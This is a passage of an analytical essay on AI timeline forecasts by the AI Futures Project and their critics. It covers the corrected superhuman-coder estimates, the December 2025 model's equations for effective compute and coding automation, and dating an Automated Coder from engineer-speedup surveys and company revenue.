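In April, Lifland estimated how long it would take to make an AI 30 times cheaper, then checked whether it would also become 30 times faster. But a superhuman coder is defined by both its speed and the number of copies, so he should have estimated how long AI labour would take to grow 27,000-fold, a figure he gets by squaring the speed (30 × 30²).

The corrected calculation uses two trends. On RE-Bench, a newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had matched the older one with about a tenth of the text after four months. That makes it ten times as fast and increases labour 100-fold, or a million-fold in a year:

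$$\frac{\log 27{,}000}{\log 1{,}000{,}000} = 0.74 \text{ years}$$

In Epoch's price data, the cost of generating text falls 30-fold in about nine months, while speed doubles. The higher speed uses up half of the savings, so a company can run 15 times as many copies. Labour therefore grows by a factor of 15 × 2² = 60 in nine months, or about 235 in a year, so the 27,000-fold increase takes 1.87 years.

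Lifland's original median was 6.9 months, and the corrected estimates are about 9 and 22 months. The forecasters didn't publish a new date for this correction. By a hand calculation, the correction would move the second method's date one to ten months later, depending on the trend. Lifland expected the RE-Bench trend to be the better guide, which would make the delay small.

The forecasters also withdrew an argument for superexponential growth. They had noted that companies were releasing models sooner after training them, with GPT-4 reportedly waiting seven months and Grok 3 only one, and thought that accounting for this would make the trend curve upward more steeply. Titotal pointed out that accounting for it has the opposite effect. Suppose two models are released 24 months apart, and the second has a horizon eight times longer, which is three doublings. Based on release dates, each doubling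 took eight months. But if the first model was ready seven months before its release and the second only one month before, they were really 30 months apart, and each doubling took ten months.

Shorter delays can make progress look faster than it is. The withdrawn argument for superexponential growth was in a footnote, and no number in the simulation came directly from it, so removing it didn't change the predicted date. It did leave less support for the 45% chance of superexponential growth, which the forecasters now defend on other grounds.

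### A later date and lower confidence

According to the forecasters, the corrections that Johnson and titotal prompted moved the first method's median from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The May update accounts for 18 of the 27 months and the speedup bug for the other nine, so the new date doesn't appear to include a correction for the mistake about cost and speed.

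Most of the delay came from Johnson's suggestions, particularly the one about diminishing returns. Of Titotal's criticisms, only the bug directly changed the published date. The objections to the superexponential curve, the RE-Bench step and the graph were about how much the evidence could support, and the forecasters could accept parts of all three without recalculating anything. They also partly agreed that their intervals were still too narrow, and added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

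Titotal refused to offer another date and endorsed none of the critique's six curves, which are based on different assumptions. If METR's long-run trend continues, AIs reach Jurkovic's required horizon in 2031 and Lifland's in 2035. The fastest curve reaches both in 2026, while on the slowest, progress stalls and AIs never reach them. Titotal argued that a model should have a strong theoretical basis or fit past data before anyone uses it to make important decisions, and that people should choose plans that work under extreme uncertainty.

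The forecasters agreed with that last piece of advice but thought it was hard to follow without rough probabilities. Someone deciding whether to start law school, for example, has to assume something about whether AI will transform the profession before the degree pays off, and refusing to give a number often means assuming that it won't.

Both sides have a point, but lower confidence also makes the predicted date later. A superhuman coder couldn't arrive before 2025, so any probability removed from 2026 and 2027 has to go to later years or to never. A reader who works on AI safety made a similar argument in a comment on the reply and put the chance that AI needs at least one more technical breakthrough above 50%. A breakthrough could take almost any length of time, so needing one would make the forecast later and much less certain.

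Titotal's critique therefore supports a median later than August 2027, but apart from the nine months added by fixing the bug, it doesn't establish how much later. Lifland's all-things-considered median of 2030 already allowed for some further delay, mainly because he expected whatever the models left out to cause more delays than speedups.

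## The December 2025 model and the change to an Automated Coder

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced both dating methods with a single simulation, the AI Futures Model. The April forecasts covered the arrival of the superhuman coder in one document and what followed in another. The new model uses one set of equations for the whole period from the present day to superintelligence. It still relies on METR's trend in task length, but it no longer uses RE-Bench or the list of gaps, and the superhuman coder is no longer its main milestone.

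### Milestones without the thirtyfold speed

The AI Futures Project now forecasts when an Automated Coder (AC), an AI that can do all of a company's coding work, will arrive. To qualify, an AI introduced into the company today and given 5% of its computing power would have to get as much coding done on its own as the company's human coders would without any AI.

The AC test drops the superhuman coder's requirements for speed and number of copies, and it compares the AI with the existing staff instead of the best engineer. Only the 5% limit stays the same. A company with 200 research engineers would need AIs that match those 200 people to meet the AC test, while a superhuman coder there would be equivalent to 5.4 million extra engineers by Lifland's corrected arithmetic.

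Engineers may still be useful to a company that has an Automated Coder, because engineers who use AI may get more done than either people or AIs alone. The company might therefore want to keep its staff, but it would lose more by giving up the AI than by dismissing the engineers.

A footnote to the announcement says that AC "has a weaker efficiency requirement". The forecasters may have accepted a weaker one because the model's next stage begins when coding no longer needs people. After that, extra coding labour matters less and less because research has to wait for experiments, so requiring 30 times the speed would delay the milestone without marking a new stage.

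The forecasters also relaxed the definition of a superhuman AI researcher, or SAR, which no longer has to work 30 times as fast or in 30 times the numbers:

| Milestone | What the AI must do | Computing power it may use |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | Match the company's human coders working without AI | 5% of the company's |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | Show as much research taste as a staff whose members are all as good as the company's best researcher, and also qualify as an AC | 1% of the company's for research taste, with 5% for coding |
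| Superintelligent AI researcher | Exceed the best researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median | Same as for a SAR |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | Automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, after three months of preparation with a large technology company's resources | Half of the country's AI computing power for any tenth of those jobs |

A TED-AI matches or beats the best human specialists in almost every kind of mental work. The model mainly tracks how good AIs are at AI research, and the forecasters say the way it converts that into general ability is very rough. The Automated Coder date therefore has a firmer basis than the TED-AI date.

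### Effective compute

The model measures AI ability on one scale, effective compute. This is the amount of computing power that a company would need to train an equally capable AI with today's methods:

$$E = C_{\text{train}} \times S$$

Here *C*<sub>train</sub> is the computing power the company uses for training and *S* is the efficiency of its software. If a company trains on ten times as many chips and its software is five times as efficient, its effective compute is 50 times as high.

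The forecasters supply two inputs, the growth of a company's computing power and the growth of its human staff. The model divides the computing power in fixed proportions among training, experiments and running AI coders. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa's simplified version of the model, approximates the forecasters' assumptions about computing power after 2030. In this version, computing power grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, and the growth rate then falls from 2-fold in 2030 to 1.25-fold by 2058. Any forecast that runs past 2029 therefore includes slower growth in its later years.

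Software efficiency, unlike the two inputs, comes from research inside the model:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = S^{1-\beta} \times T \times X$$

*T* is research taste, *X* is the rate at which the company completes useful experiments, and *β* sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find. The forecasters' median value of *β* is about 0.3. At that value, once software is ten times as efficient, the same research effort improves it only about half as fast in percentage terms, so effort has to roughly double with every tenfold gain to keep the pace steady.

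### How task length sets the target

Older models also used effective compute, but had to estimate how much of it a human-level AI would need. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report based its estimate on the computation needed to train a human brain. The AI Futures Project thinks extrapolating METR's measurements gives better evidence.

The forecasters first estimate how effective compute would grow if AI did not help with research. They use this to replace the dates in METR's trend with levels of effective compute. They then extend the trend until it reaches the time horizon they think an Automated Coder would need. The effective compute at that point becomes the requirement for building one, regardless of when a company reaches it.

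The time horizon has no other role in the model, but it strongly affects the predicted date. Lifland's required horizon is 125 years, which the model's website rounds to 130. Suppose the best AI has a half-hour horizon that doubles every 5.5 months, Lifland's median estimate. At 2,000 working hours a year, it needs about 19 doublings to reach 125 years. In METR's simplified model, computing power grows 2.6-fold a year and software efficiency 5-fold in early 2026. Effective compute therefore grows 13-fold a year, and each doubling of the horizon takes a 3.2-fold increase.

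If every doubling of the time horizon takes the same increase in effective compute, an Automated Coder needs about 4.6 billion times as much as the best AI today. If each doubling takes 10% less progress than the one before, it needs only about 26,000 times as much. At today's pace, that would take almost nine years in the first case and four in the second. The forecasters can measure the current doubling time, but which case is right depends on how hard doublings will be at task lengths that nobody has tested.

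### Combining people and AI in coding

The share of coding tasks that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. The forecasters set the curve so that it reproduces their estimate of how much AI helps coders today and reaches 100% at the effective compute required for an AC.

The curve levels off above 100%, at 105% by default. If it levelled off at exactly 100%, people would always do some important coding tasks better than AI, which the AI Futures Project considers unrealistic. METR calls the choice of 105% somewhat arbitrary. In Kwa's version, AI approaches full automation but never reaches it.

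For each coding task *i*, the model adds the people working on it, *H<sub>i</sub>*, to the computing power running AI on it, *A<sub>i</sub>*, multiplied by the AI's efficiency, *η<sub>i</sub>*:

$$G_i = H_i + \eta_i A_i$$

The efficiency is zero until AI can do the task and then rises with effective compute. The model spreads people and computing power across tasks in the best possible way and combines the tasks into total coding labour:

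$$L = \left(\int_0^1 G_i^{-2}\, di\right)^{-1/2}$$

The exponent of −2 means that extra work on one task does little to make up for a lack of work on another. If a task is left undone, total labour is zero. In the model, AIs working alone therefore can't match an unaided human staff until they can do every task.

The next step takes the square root of *L*, because programmers who work side by side get in one another's way. A hundred times as many programmers count as one programming staff working ten times as fast. The model then combines this labour with the computing power for experiments:

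$$X = \left(\alpha\, C_{\text{exp}}^{-0.155} + (1-\alpha)\left(\sqrt{L}\right)^{-0.155}\right)^{-1/0.155}$$

Computing power also has diminishing returns, so *C*<sub>exp</sub> is the amount available for experiments, raised to the power 0.65. Since the exponents in the equation are negative, neither input can fully replace the other. Even with unlimited coding labour, research proceeds only as fast as the experiments allow.

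The forecasters' 90% interval for the speed of research with unlimited coding labour is 2 to 201 times the present speed. The table uses the geometric midpoint, 20, and holds computing power and research taste constant. It also assumes that AI does its share of the coding instantly, so the speedups for partial automation are upper limits if the midpoint is right.

| Share of coding tasks that AI does | Coding labour, compared with people alone | Coding speed after the square root | Speed of research |
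|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 78% | 9.7 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 32 | 5.6 | 1.8 |
| 99% | 1,000 | 32 | 2.9 |
| All, with the labour of a superhuman coder | 27,000 | 164 | 4.3 |

The 1.1 in the top row matches Lifland's estimate of how much AI was speeding up software research in late 2025. The 4.3 in the bottom row is close to the multiplier of 5 that Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed for a superhuman coder, although the 4.3 depends on using 20 as the midpoint. Between the two, automation speeds up research surprisingly little, because even when AI does 90% of the coding, people still have to do the rest and the experiments still take time.

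### Research taste and the feedback loop

Automating coding is the first of the model's three stages. In the second, AIs improve at choosing and interpreting experiments, a skill called research taste, until one qualifies as a superhuman AI researcher (SAR). The model assumes that research taste is skewed among people, with the best researcher in a thousand getting 3.7 times as much value out of each experiment as the median one. It places AIs on the same scale and assumes their taste rises with effective compute.

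In the model, the company replaces each researcher with AI once the AI has better research taste, starting with the weakest. The company's overall taste is the average across the remaining researchers and the AIs that replaced the others, so it rises slowly at first and faster once AIs surpass most of the staff. A superintelligent AI researcher would be 9.3 standard deviations above the median and would get about 50 times as much value from each experiment.

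The figure of 50 depends on the assumption that each standard deviation of taste brings the same proportional gain at every level. Kwa said he had no idea whether this held so far beyond the best people. A developer of the model replied that taste levels off eventually and that the assumption seemed good within the human range, according to a survey of 12 people. That survey can't support a figure for an AI more than six standard deviations above the best researcher.

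The third stage begins when AI does all the research. Better AIs have better taste, which produces better software and therefore better AIs. This loop speeds up on its own only if taste improves faster than ideas become harder to find. If taste doubles *m* times for each doubling of effective compute, and nothing else changes, each doubling of research speed takes

$$2^{\beta/m - 1}$$

times as long as the last. The forecasters' median values give 2^(0.315/0.248 − 1), or about 1.2, so each doubling would take 20% longer than the one before. The April 2025 takeoff forecast had implied a ratio of about 0.7.

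The median case therefore no longer includes an explosion driven by taste alone, but 38% of the simulated runs do, and 17% are at least as fast as the older forecast on this measure. Growth in computing power, which the older forecast left out, speeds up all the runs. Lifland's runs give a 26% chance of getting from an AC to superintelligence within a year and a 43% chance within three. He raised these to 30% and 60% in his own forecast, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy.

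The date of the AC also affects how fast AI progresses afterward. The forecasters delayed the AC to around the start of 2040 in two model runs, once by making later doublings harder and once by lengthening the current doubling time. Both runs reached superintelligence 50 months after the AC. The forecasters attributed this slow pace mostly to computing power, which grows more slowly by then.

### Measured and guessed settings

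The full model has 33 settings, compared with eight in Kwa's simplified version, and the AI Futures Project says that data support only some of them. The time horizons of existing AIs come from METR's tests. Estimates of past growth in computing power and software efficiency also come from data, although those for software are much less certain. To estimate how fast AI's research taste improves, the forecasters used records of how quickly AIs had moved through the human range on other skills.

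The spread of taste among researchers rests partly on small surveys. The effect of unlimited coding labour, the required time horizon and the rate at which doublings of that horizon get easier are all judgements about a situation that no company has experienced. Despite the model's detailed equations, the last two guesses largely determine how much effective compute an AC needs.

### Why the date moved three to five years

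The forecasters compared the two models' dates for a superhuman coder, because comparing the old date for that milestone with the new date for an Automated Coder, which is an easier milestone, would have understated the delay. With median settings, the old model's date for a superhuman coder was 2027 to 2028 and the new model's was 2032. The new model's median date for an Automated Coder was earlier, late 2030 with Lifland's settings.

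The AI Futures Project at first described the delay as about three years and attributed most of it to smaller speedups from AI before full automation. It later changed this to three to five years, "in significant part" because of the smaller speedups. It still says that better modelling of AI's contribution to research changed its views more than new evidence did.

The December model's equations give smaller speedups than the April model's. Suppose AI can do 30% of coding tasks today and the share follows the model's curve up to 100%. Halfway to an AC, measured in doublings of effective compute, AI can do 78% of the tasks. According to the table, research is then about 1.5 times as fast as it would be without AI. At the halfway point of the April model, Lifland's multiplier was 3.06, or 1.87 without the bug. AI also helps less in the last stretch, where the April multiplier rose toward 8.5.

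The corrections to the old model offer another way to estimate the split. They had already delayed the first method's median by 27 months. About 22 of those months came from the corrections for diminishing returns to research and the multiplier bug, which both concern how much AI helps, so most of the delay up to that point had the cause that the forecasters gave.

Some of the remaining delay comes from other inputs. Lifland's median doubling time rose from 4.5 months to 5.5, and his required horizon rose from 10 work-years to 125 even though the milestone became easier. From the April forecast's 15-minute horizon, and without any speedup from AI, these two changes add about 11 months if each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, or three years if doubling times stay constant. The new model also includes the slower growth in computing power around 2030, which matters more once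 the date is that late.

The size of the delay also depends on whose settings one uses. Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, told a reader that his own shift was more like 2027 to 2029.

### Objections to the required horizon

Kwa raised several objections in the comments on the LessWrong copy of the announcement, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). He found it unclear what a three-year horizon would mean, even if METR's tests were extended to much longer tasks as the forecasters imagined. It could mean doing a person's three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or with less feedback. One of the developers pointed him to Lifland's written reasons for the 130-year estimate and said the team would like to set the target in other ways too, but had run out of time before the launch.

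Kwa also thought that a horizon of three years, let alone 125, was "complete overkill" for automating enough coding that experiments and taste became the bottleneck. Kokotajlo agreed about the 125 years and said this was a big part of why his own figure was lower. Another reader thought the long horizon was mostly reasonable as a way to allow for tacit knowledge, know-how that a company's staff never write down.

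Reducing the requirement from 125 years to three removes about 5.4 doublings, which is two and a half years of progress at 5.5 months each. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the difference is less than six months, so the disagreement matters much less to people who accept the superexponential curve.

A physicist commenting on the group's blog rejected that curve, arguing that a programmer who spends a quarter of a 40-year career coding codes for only ten years in total. An AI with a ten-year horizon would therefore already be superhuman, and its horizon could keep growing exponentially without ever becoming infinite. Chess programs, for example, passed the best players long ago, but their ratings are still finite.

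In reply, Kokotajlo pointed to a simple model, which the AI Futures Project's readers then debated. Suppose both a person and an AI do better work the longer they spend on a task, and the AI starts ahead but improves more slowly. Its horizon is the point at which the person catches up:

$$\text{horizon} = \frac{\text{AI's head start}}{\text{person's rate of improvement} - \text{AI's rate}}$$

If an AI starts 5 points ahead of a person who gains 2 points an hour, and the AI gains 1 point an hour, the person catches up after 5 hours, which is the AI's horizon. The horizon is 10 hours if the AI gains 1.5 points an hour and 50 hours if it gains 1.9. If it gains 2, the person never catches up, and the horizon is infinite even though the AI's abilities are finite.

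The physicist objected that performance doesn't rise in a straight line, because more computing time brings smaller and smaller gains, and eventually none. Kokotajlo answered that curved versions of the model gave the same qualitative result. He also accepted that it was reasonable to combine an exponential trend with a lower required horizon, which the model's settings allow. The simple model explains how an infinite horizon is possible, but doesn't predict when AI's rate of improvement will match a person's.

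Another commenter on LessWrong argued that the shape of METR's curve shouldn't affect the AC date at all. The horizon may become infinite because of how METR defines it, without AIs becoming more capable any sooner. If so, an upward bend in the curve is evidence about the measuring scale, and only weak evidence about the effective compute that full automation needs. The commenter accepted that the two might be partly related and wanted the curve's shape to count for less. The reply was that a very long horizon is direct evidence that an AI could automate coding.

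The commenter has the stronger argument, at least for the steep part of the curve. If a small gain in ability can turn a ten-year horizon into a 100-year one, an AI with the longer horizon may be only slightly better at coding. A forecaster who thinks the curve gets that steep should consider raising the required horizon, but the model sets it separately from the curve's steepness.

### Objections about temporary gains, costs and taste

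A different LessWrong reader suspected that recent progress was a one-time acceleration. Companies had used very little reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns from whether its attempts succeed, before scaling it up. The reader cited an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that a million-fold increase in this kind of training had at most doubled total training costs, while another million-fold increase would multiply them by a million. Companies had also bought expensive practice material from human experts and let their models use more computing time per answer.

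Lifland thought that his uncertainty about the doubling time covered this, and noted that his median of 5.5 months was already slower than the recent trend. The same reader imagined an Automated Coder (AC) that was possible in 2031 but too expensive to use until 2035. Lifland replied that, by the definition, such an AI would be an expensive imitation in 2031 and become an AC in 2035. The 5% limit on computing power therefore still matters, even without the thirtyfold requirements.

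On the group's blog, a reader worried that the required horizon might be too long. METR had given most AIs in its original paper only basic software tools, and better tools might let an AI complete much longer projects by splitting them into parts and checking each one. The reply called this a valid concern that might justify a somewhat lower requirement, but said that METR had since compared its tools with others and become more confident in them.

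Other critics questioned using effective compute to extend the trend. One argued that a straight-line trend over time would forecast better than a model that tries to predict a slowdown in investment, and that this would have been true for computer chips in 1990. In the commenter's own comparison, time fit the chip data slightly better than cumulative investment did. Another reader cited a study of 62 technologies in which cumulative production predicted costs slightly better than time. Kokotajlo asked why a moderate change in investment shouldn't alter the trend somewhat if a massive change would end it. His argument is a good reason to model investment, but the evidence from other technologies hardly favours either method.

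One commenter objected to how the model treats research taste, and nobody in the discussion answered the objection directly. The commenter described taste as experience that researchers gain by running experiments and that goes out of date as the field moves on. In the model, an AI's taste depends only on effective compute. If the commenter is right, AIs might need many new experiments before they could match the best researchers, and a compute shortage would slow the second stage in two ways.

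METR's simplified model avoids several of these disputes. Kwa left out time horizons, research taste and superexponential growth, and assumed that extra work on one task can't make up for too little work on another. His median date for the automation of 99% of AI research was 2032, so a model can produce an early-2030s date without assuming an infinite time horizon. But Kwa spent only about 15 hours on the model and took his parameter values largely from other forecasts and from asking around, so his result is not independent confirmation of the early-2030s dates. His milestone also covers all AI research, while an AC covers only coding.

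A reader of the group's blog asked whether anyone could test the new model before an AC appeared or 2031 ended without one. The model's coding equations can be tested sooner because they imply how much AI should be speeding up a company's programmers at each point along the way. Kokotajlo said he was eager for real-world data on those speedups to compare with the model's predictions.

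## Coding speedup and revenue as other ways to set the date

By August 2026, Kokotajlo and his colleagues were using estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers to set the date as well as to check the model's predictions. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave two reasons for looking beyond task length: nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder (AC) would need, and people disagree about how steeply the trend will curve. Critics of the December model had raised both points.

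Kwa had made a similar argument in February, in the note on his simplified model for METR. He suspected that even rough estimates of the speedup would narrow the range of dates. Lifland was sceptical at the time because there was so little evidence about how large the speedup was or how fast it was growing. Six months later he and his co-authors gave the speedup more weight than time horizons or their third method, company revenue.

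### Three numbers and a date

Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up the software engineers at an AI company. The simplest version of the method assumes that the extra speed, uplift minus 1, grows exponentially, so an uplift of 1.1 becomes 1.2 after one doubling and 1.4 after two. Lifland meant to make the same assumption about research speedups in April 2025, but a bug in the code prevented it.

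If *u* is today's uplift, *u*<sub>AC</sub> is the uplift at which an AC arrives and *d* is the doubling time, the wait is

$$T = d \times \log_2\left(\frac{u_{\text{AC}} - 1}{u - 1}\right)$$

Kokotajlo's median estimates are that AI makes engineers 2 times as fast today, that they will be 20 times as fast when an AC arrives, and that the extra speed (the speedup minus 1) doubles every five months. The extra speed has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from mid-August 2026, the AC would arrive in May 2028. Engineers would be 3 times as fast as without AI in January 2027, 5 times in June and 9 times in November. If the extra speed doubled every 3.6 months instead, the AC would arrive after 15 months, in November 2027.

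The target matters much less here than with time horizons. Raising it from 20x to 32x adds less than one doubling, or about three and a half months. By comparison, cutting Lifland's required horizon from 125 years to three removes more than five doublings. The shape of the curve also matters less. If each doubling of the extra speed took 10% less time than the one before, the wait would be 18 months instead of 21.

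The 32x speedup comes from the full AI Futures Model with median settings. The forecasters expect the true figure to be somewhat lower because the model doesn't account for using AI on tasks it does less efficiently than people. In the model, an AI that takes over a task is somewhat faster than a person from the start. A real company might hand the task over earlier, while the AI is still slow or wasteful at it, so AIs could do all of the company's coding while the overall speedup was still below 32x.

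Either figure could be reasonable even for an AI that only has to match engineers working without AI, because such an AI has to manage the hardest coding tasks, and by then it will be very fast at the rest. Under the December model's formulas, coding runs 32 times as fast when AI does 99% of the tasks instantly and people do the last 1%.

A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog questioned this step from speedup to replacement. The reader argued that an AI that needs a programmer produces nothing without one, however much it speeds that programmer up, and wanted evidence of AIs working independently. The reply was that AIs were already doing a growing share of the coding and would eventually do all of it, so the speedup was a fair proxy. The reader later decided that the error could go either way. Managers might turn to AI instead of their staff well before the speedup reached 32x, or AI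 might speed up the best programmers by far more than 32x while managers still needed them.

The reader's worry seems right about the last few percent of tasks. A speedup comes from the tasks that AI can already help with, so it can't show how long the remaining ones will take. Brendan Halstead, who joined Lifland and Kokotajlo as a forecaster, suggested that the trend could slow near the end if companies can't improve an AI's judgement and trustworthiness as quickly as its technical skill, since those weaknesses might hold back its coding.

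In the full model, forecasters enter today's uplift, its doubling time and an assumption about how widely coding tasks vary in difficulty, but no target. The model uses these to calculate how much effective compute an AI would need to do every task. A reader who copied figures from the model's website reported a median of October 2027 with Kokotajlo's settings, and an 80% interval from November 2026 to May 2031. That median is seven months earlier than the simple formula's date. In the full model, the doublings get shorter as AI approaches the last tasks, and AI's help with research also changes how fast effective compute grows.

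### Staff surveys at Anthropic

Kokotajlo bases his doubling time on estimates by employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, of how much those models speed up their own work. In September 2025 their median estimate was a 1.25x speedup with Claude Sonnet 4.5. About seven months later, the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety report released with the model, gave a geometric mean of about 4x. The extra speed had grown from 0.25 to 3, which is 3.6 doublings, or one about every two months.

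The forecasters thought that was too fast, because Mythos Preview was ahead of the company's earlier trend on benchmarks. They estimated when a model that good would have arrived on that trend. Their estimate stretches the seven months to about a year and gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo settled on five months, partly out of deference to Lifland and to Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, who both had the impression that growth was slower.

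The two surveys are hard to compare. The September one covered seven researchers chosen from the 30 heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, six of whom reported productivity gains of 15%, 20%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 100%. The April figure came from a Slack poll of 130 people, according to METR (2026). The forecasters also compared September's median with April's geometric mean. The geometric mean of the six September answers is 1.35x, and starting from that would lengthen the 3.5 months to about four. Anthropic's larger staff survey in 2025 found a 50% boost, and starting from 1.5x would lengthen it to almost five.

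Staff probably overestimate how much AI helps them, but the forecasters pointed out that this affects the doubling time only if the exaggeration has grown. Kokotajlo's 2x estimate implies a third of the extra speed that staff reported in the April survey. If staff had exaggerated by the same factor in September, the true uplift then would have been 1.08x, which is believable. If the September answers were accurate and only the April answers were inflated, the extra speed has doubled just twice, and the doubling time is more than six months.

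The exaggeration has probably grown. As AI gets better, people use it for jobs they would never have done by hand, and they may count all the time those jobs would have taken as time saved. METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but said their work was only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR phrased the question. A company deciding whether to keep its engineers would care about the value.

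The same workers gave a median of 1.3x for the value of their work in March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and they expected 2.5x by March 2027. The past change implies that the gain above 1x doubles about every seven months, and the expected change implies a doubling time of more than 20 months. These estimates are weak evidence because only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. But the respondents' jobs and the question wording stayed the same across the years, which isn't true of Anthropic's surveys.

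Anthropic estimated that the 4x uplift made overall research progress less than twice as fast, because promising ideas still need computing power, and that doubling the pace would take an uplift about ten times larger. In a separate survey, only one of 18 employees thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer.

In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt complained that nobody outside Anthropic knew what question the staff had answered. He wrote that "4x" could mean AI was as useful as having every employee work four times as fast, or only as useful as having four times as many employees, which is worth much less. It could also mean that staff would need four times as long to do last week's work without AI.

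Greenblatt's own guess in April was that AI was worth a 1.55x speedup of all employees and a 1.75x speedup of research engineering. He thought a true speedup of 4x was very unlikely, but that it would cut his median wait for an AC from four years to about 1.3. Kokotajlo cites a private estimate by Greenblatt of 1.7x for all AI research labour, and presumes the figure for coding alone is higher. Both estimates are the judgement of one well-informed outsider, who described his April figures as having low confidence and low precision.

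### Measured time and merged code

METR is the only one of Kokotajlo's sources that has run experiments. In early 2025 its researchers let experienced open-source developers choose tasks from their own projects, then decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. A second round began in August 2025, for which METR (2026) had data from 57 developers on more than 800 tasks. With AI, the ten developers who had also taken part in the first round needed 18% less time, an uplift of about 1.2x, and the new recruits needed 4% less, an uplift of about 1.04x.

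Both estimates are probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but two with AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to report their time. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) raised METR's overall estimate from 6% to about 20% using values that favour high speedups.

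Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as "something like a lower bound". An uplift below that seems very unlikely for engineers at an AI company in August 2026, because they had better models than the developers had in late 2025. But 1.04x is not a statistical lower bound, since the confidence intervals for both groups extend to a 9% slowdown.

Kwa (2026) tried to infer the uplift from how much code people produce. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that AI helps with nothing else, and that research output is the square root of coding output times the square root of everything else. Under these assumptions, eight times as much code means √8, or 2.83, times as much research.

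That result hardly changes if one varies how easily extra code can make up for a lack of other work, which economists measure as an elasticity of substitution:

| Elasticity of substitution | Implied speedup per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Overall research uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (code is a poor substitute) | 23x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 (code is a good substitute) | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |

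If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers spend less time coding, so only a very large speedup can explain the extra code. If it is a good substitute, they spend more time coding, and a smaller speedup is enough. The overall uplift is about the same in both cases, but the forecasters' method uses the coding speedup, which varies from 4.8x to 23x. In the top row, Anthropic would already have passed Kokotajlo's 20x target while still employing programmers.

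The raw line count probably overstates the gain. In METR's early 2025 experiment, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing the eightfold increase by 1.83, a rough central figure, and assuming that AI helps less with high-stakes code, lowers Kwa's overall uplift to about 2x. Some of the code may also be of little use, like the web interfaces that METR staff now generate but would never have written by hand. Kwa's central estimate was 2.5x, and others at METR disagreed with his assumptions.

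Epoch AI used another method to study 41 main contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. It had language models estimate how long each contribution would have taken an engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of working days contained work estimated at more than 24 hours, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch calls this an upper limit on the time saved, for the same reason that Kwa distrusts line counts.

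Using these figures in the simple formula, one at a time, shows how much depends on them:

| Change to Kokotajlo's medians | Months to an AC | Date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift today of 4x (Anthropic's staff) | 13 | September 2027 |
| Uplift today of 1.7x (Greenblatt) | 24 | August 2028 |
| Uplift today of 1.04x (METR's new recruits) | 44 | Spring 2030 |
| Doubling time of 3.6 months | 15 | November 2027 |
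| Doubling time of 6.9 months (METR's survey, past year) | 29 | January 2029 |
| Doubling time of 20.5 months (METR's survey, coming year) | 87 | November 2033 |

Kokotajlo's 2x estimate is a fair reading of the mixed evidence. His five-month doubling time is harder to defend over a seven-month one, because the best data on growth come from small surveys that asked different people in different ways. The doubling time also applies to every doubling still needed, so an error in it shifts the predicted date more when the target is further away.

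### Revenue

The revenue method relates the leading AI developer's annualized revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that Epoch calculates from many benchmarks. The AI Futures Project found that this revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index. The index was rising by about 15 points a year, so revenue had been growing about tenfold a year. The forecasters extend this relationship and guess how much revenue the leading company will have when it develops an automated coder (AC).

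As a made-up example, suppose a company earns $50 billion a year and a forecaster guesses that an AC will arrive when annual revenue reaches $1 trillion. That twentyfold rise takes about 20 index points, or 16 months. If the forecaster guesses $5 trillion instead, the rise takes 30 points, or two years. Because revenue is linked to the index instead of the calendar, the model can account for slower growth in data centres, or for faster progress once AI helps with research.

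The forecasters didn't expect the tenfold figure to last. Their median for current growth was five- to sevenfold a year, which at the same pace of progress means roughly 18 to 21 index points for each tenfold rise in revenue. They gave several reasons why the link between revenue and the index might not hold. A company can earn more by moving chips from research to serving customers, or its profit margins can change, and neither makes its AI better at coding.

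Readers of the blog thought revenue was the weakest of the three measures. One argued that much AI revenue in 2026 came from corporate trials and from deals in which suppliers finance their own customers, so revenue could keep rising even if capability did not improve. Another expected revenue to understate progress, because several equally good companies would compete prices down even as their models improved. A company may also keep its best model to itself. When Greenblatt wrote about Mythos Preview, Anthropic had no plans to release it publicly, and an AC that a company uses only internally brings in no revenue directly.

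The hardest part of using revenue to date the milestone is choosing the target. Nobody knows whether a company with an automated coder (AC) would earn hundreds of billions of dollars or several trillion, and neither the milestone's definition nor past data helps much. But accountants can count revenue, whereas the speedup AI gives engineers has to be estimated.

### Agreement between the methods

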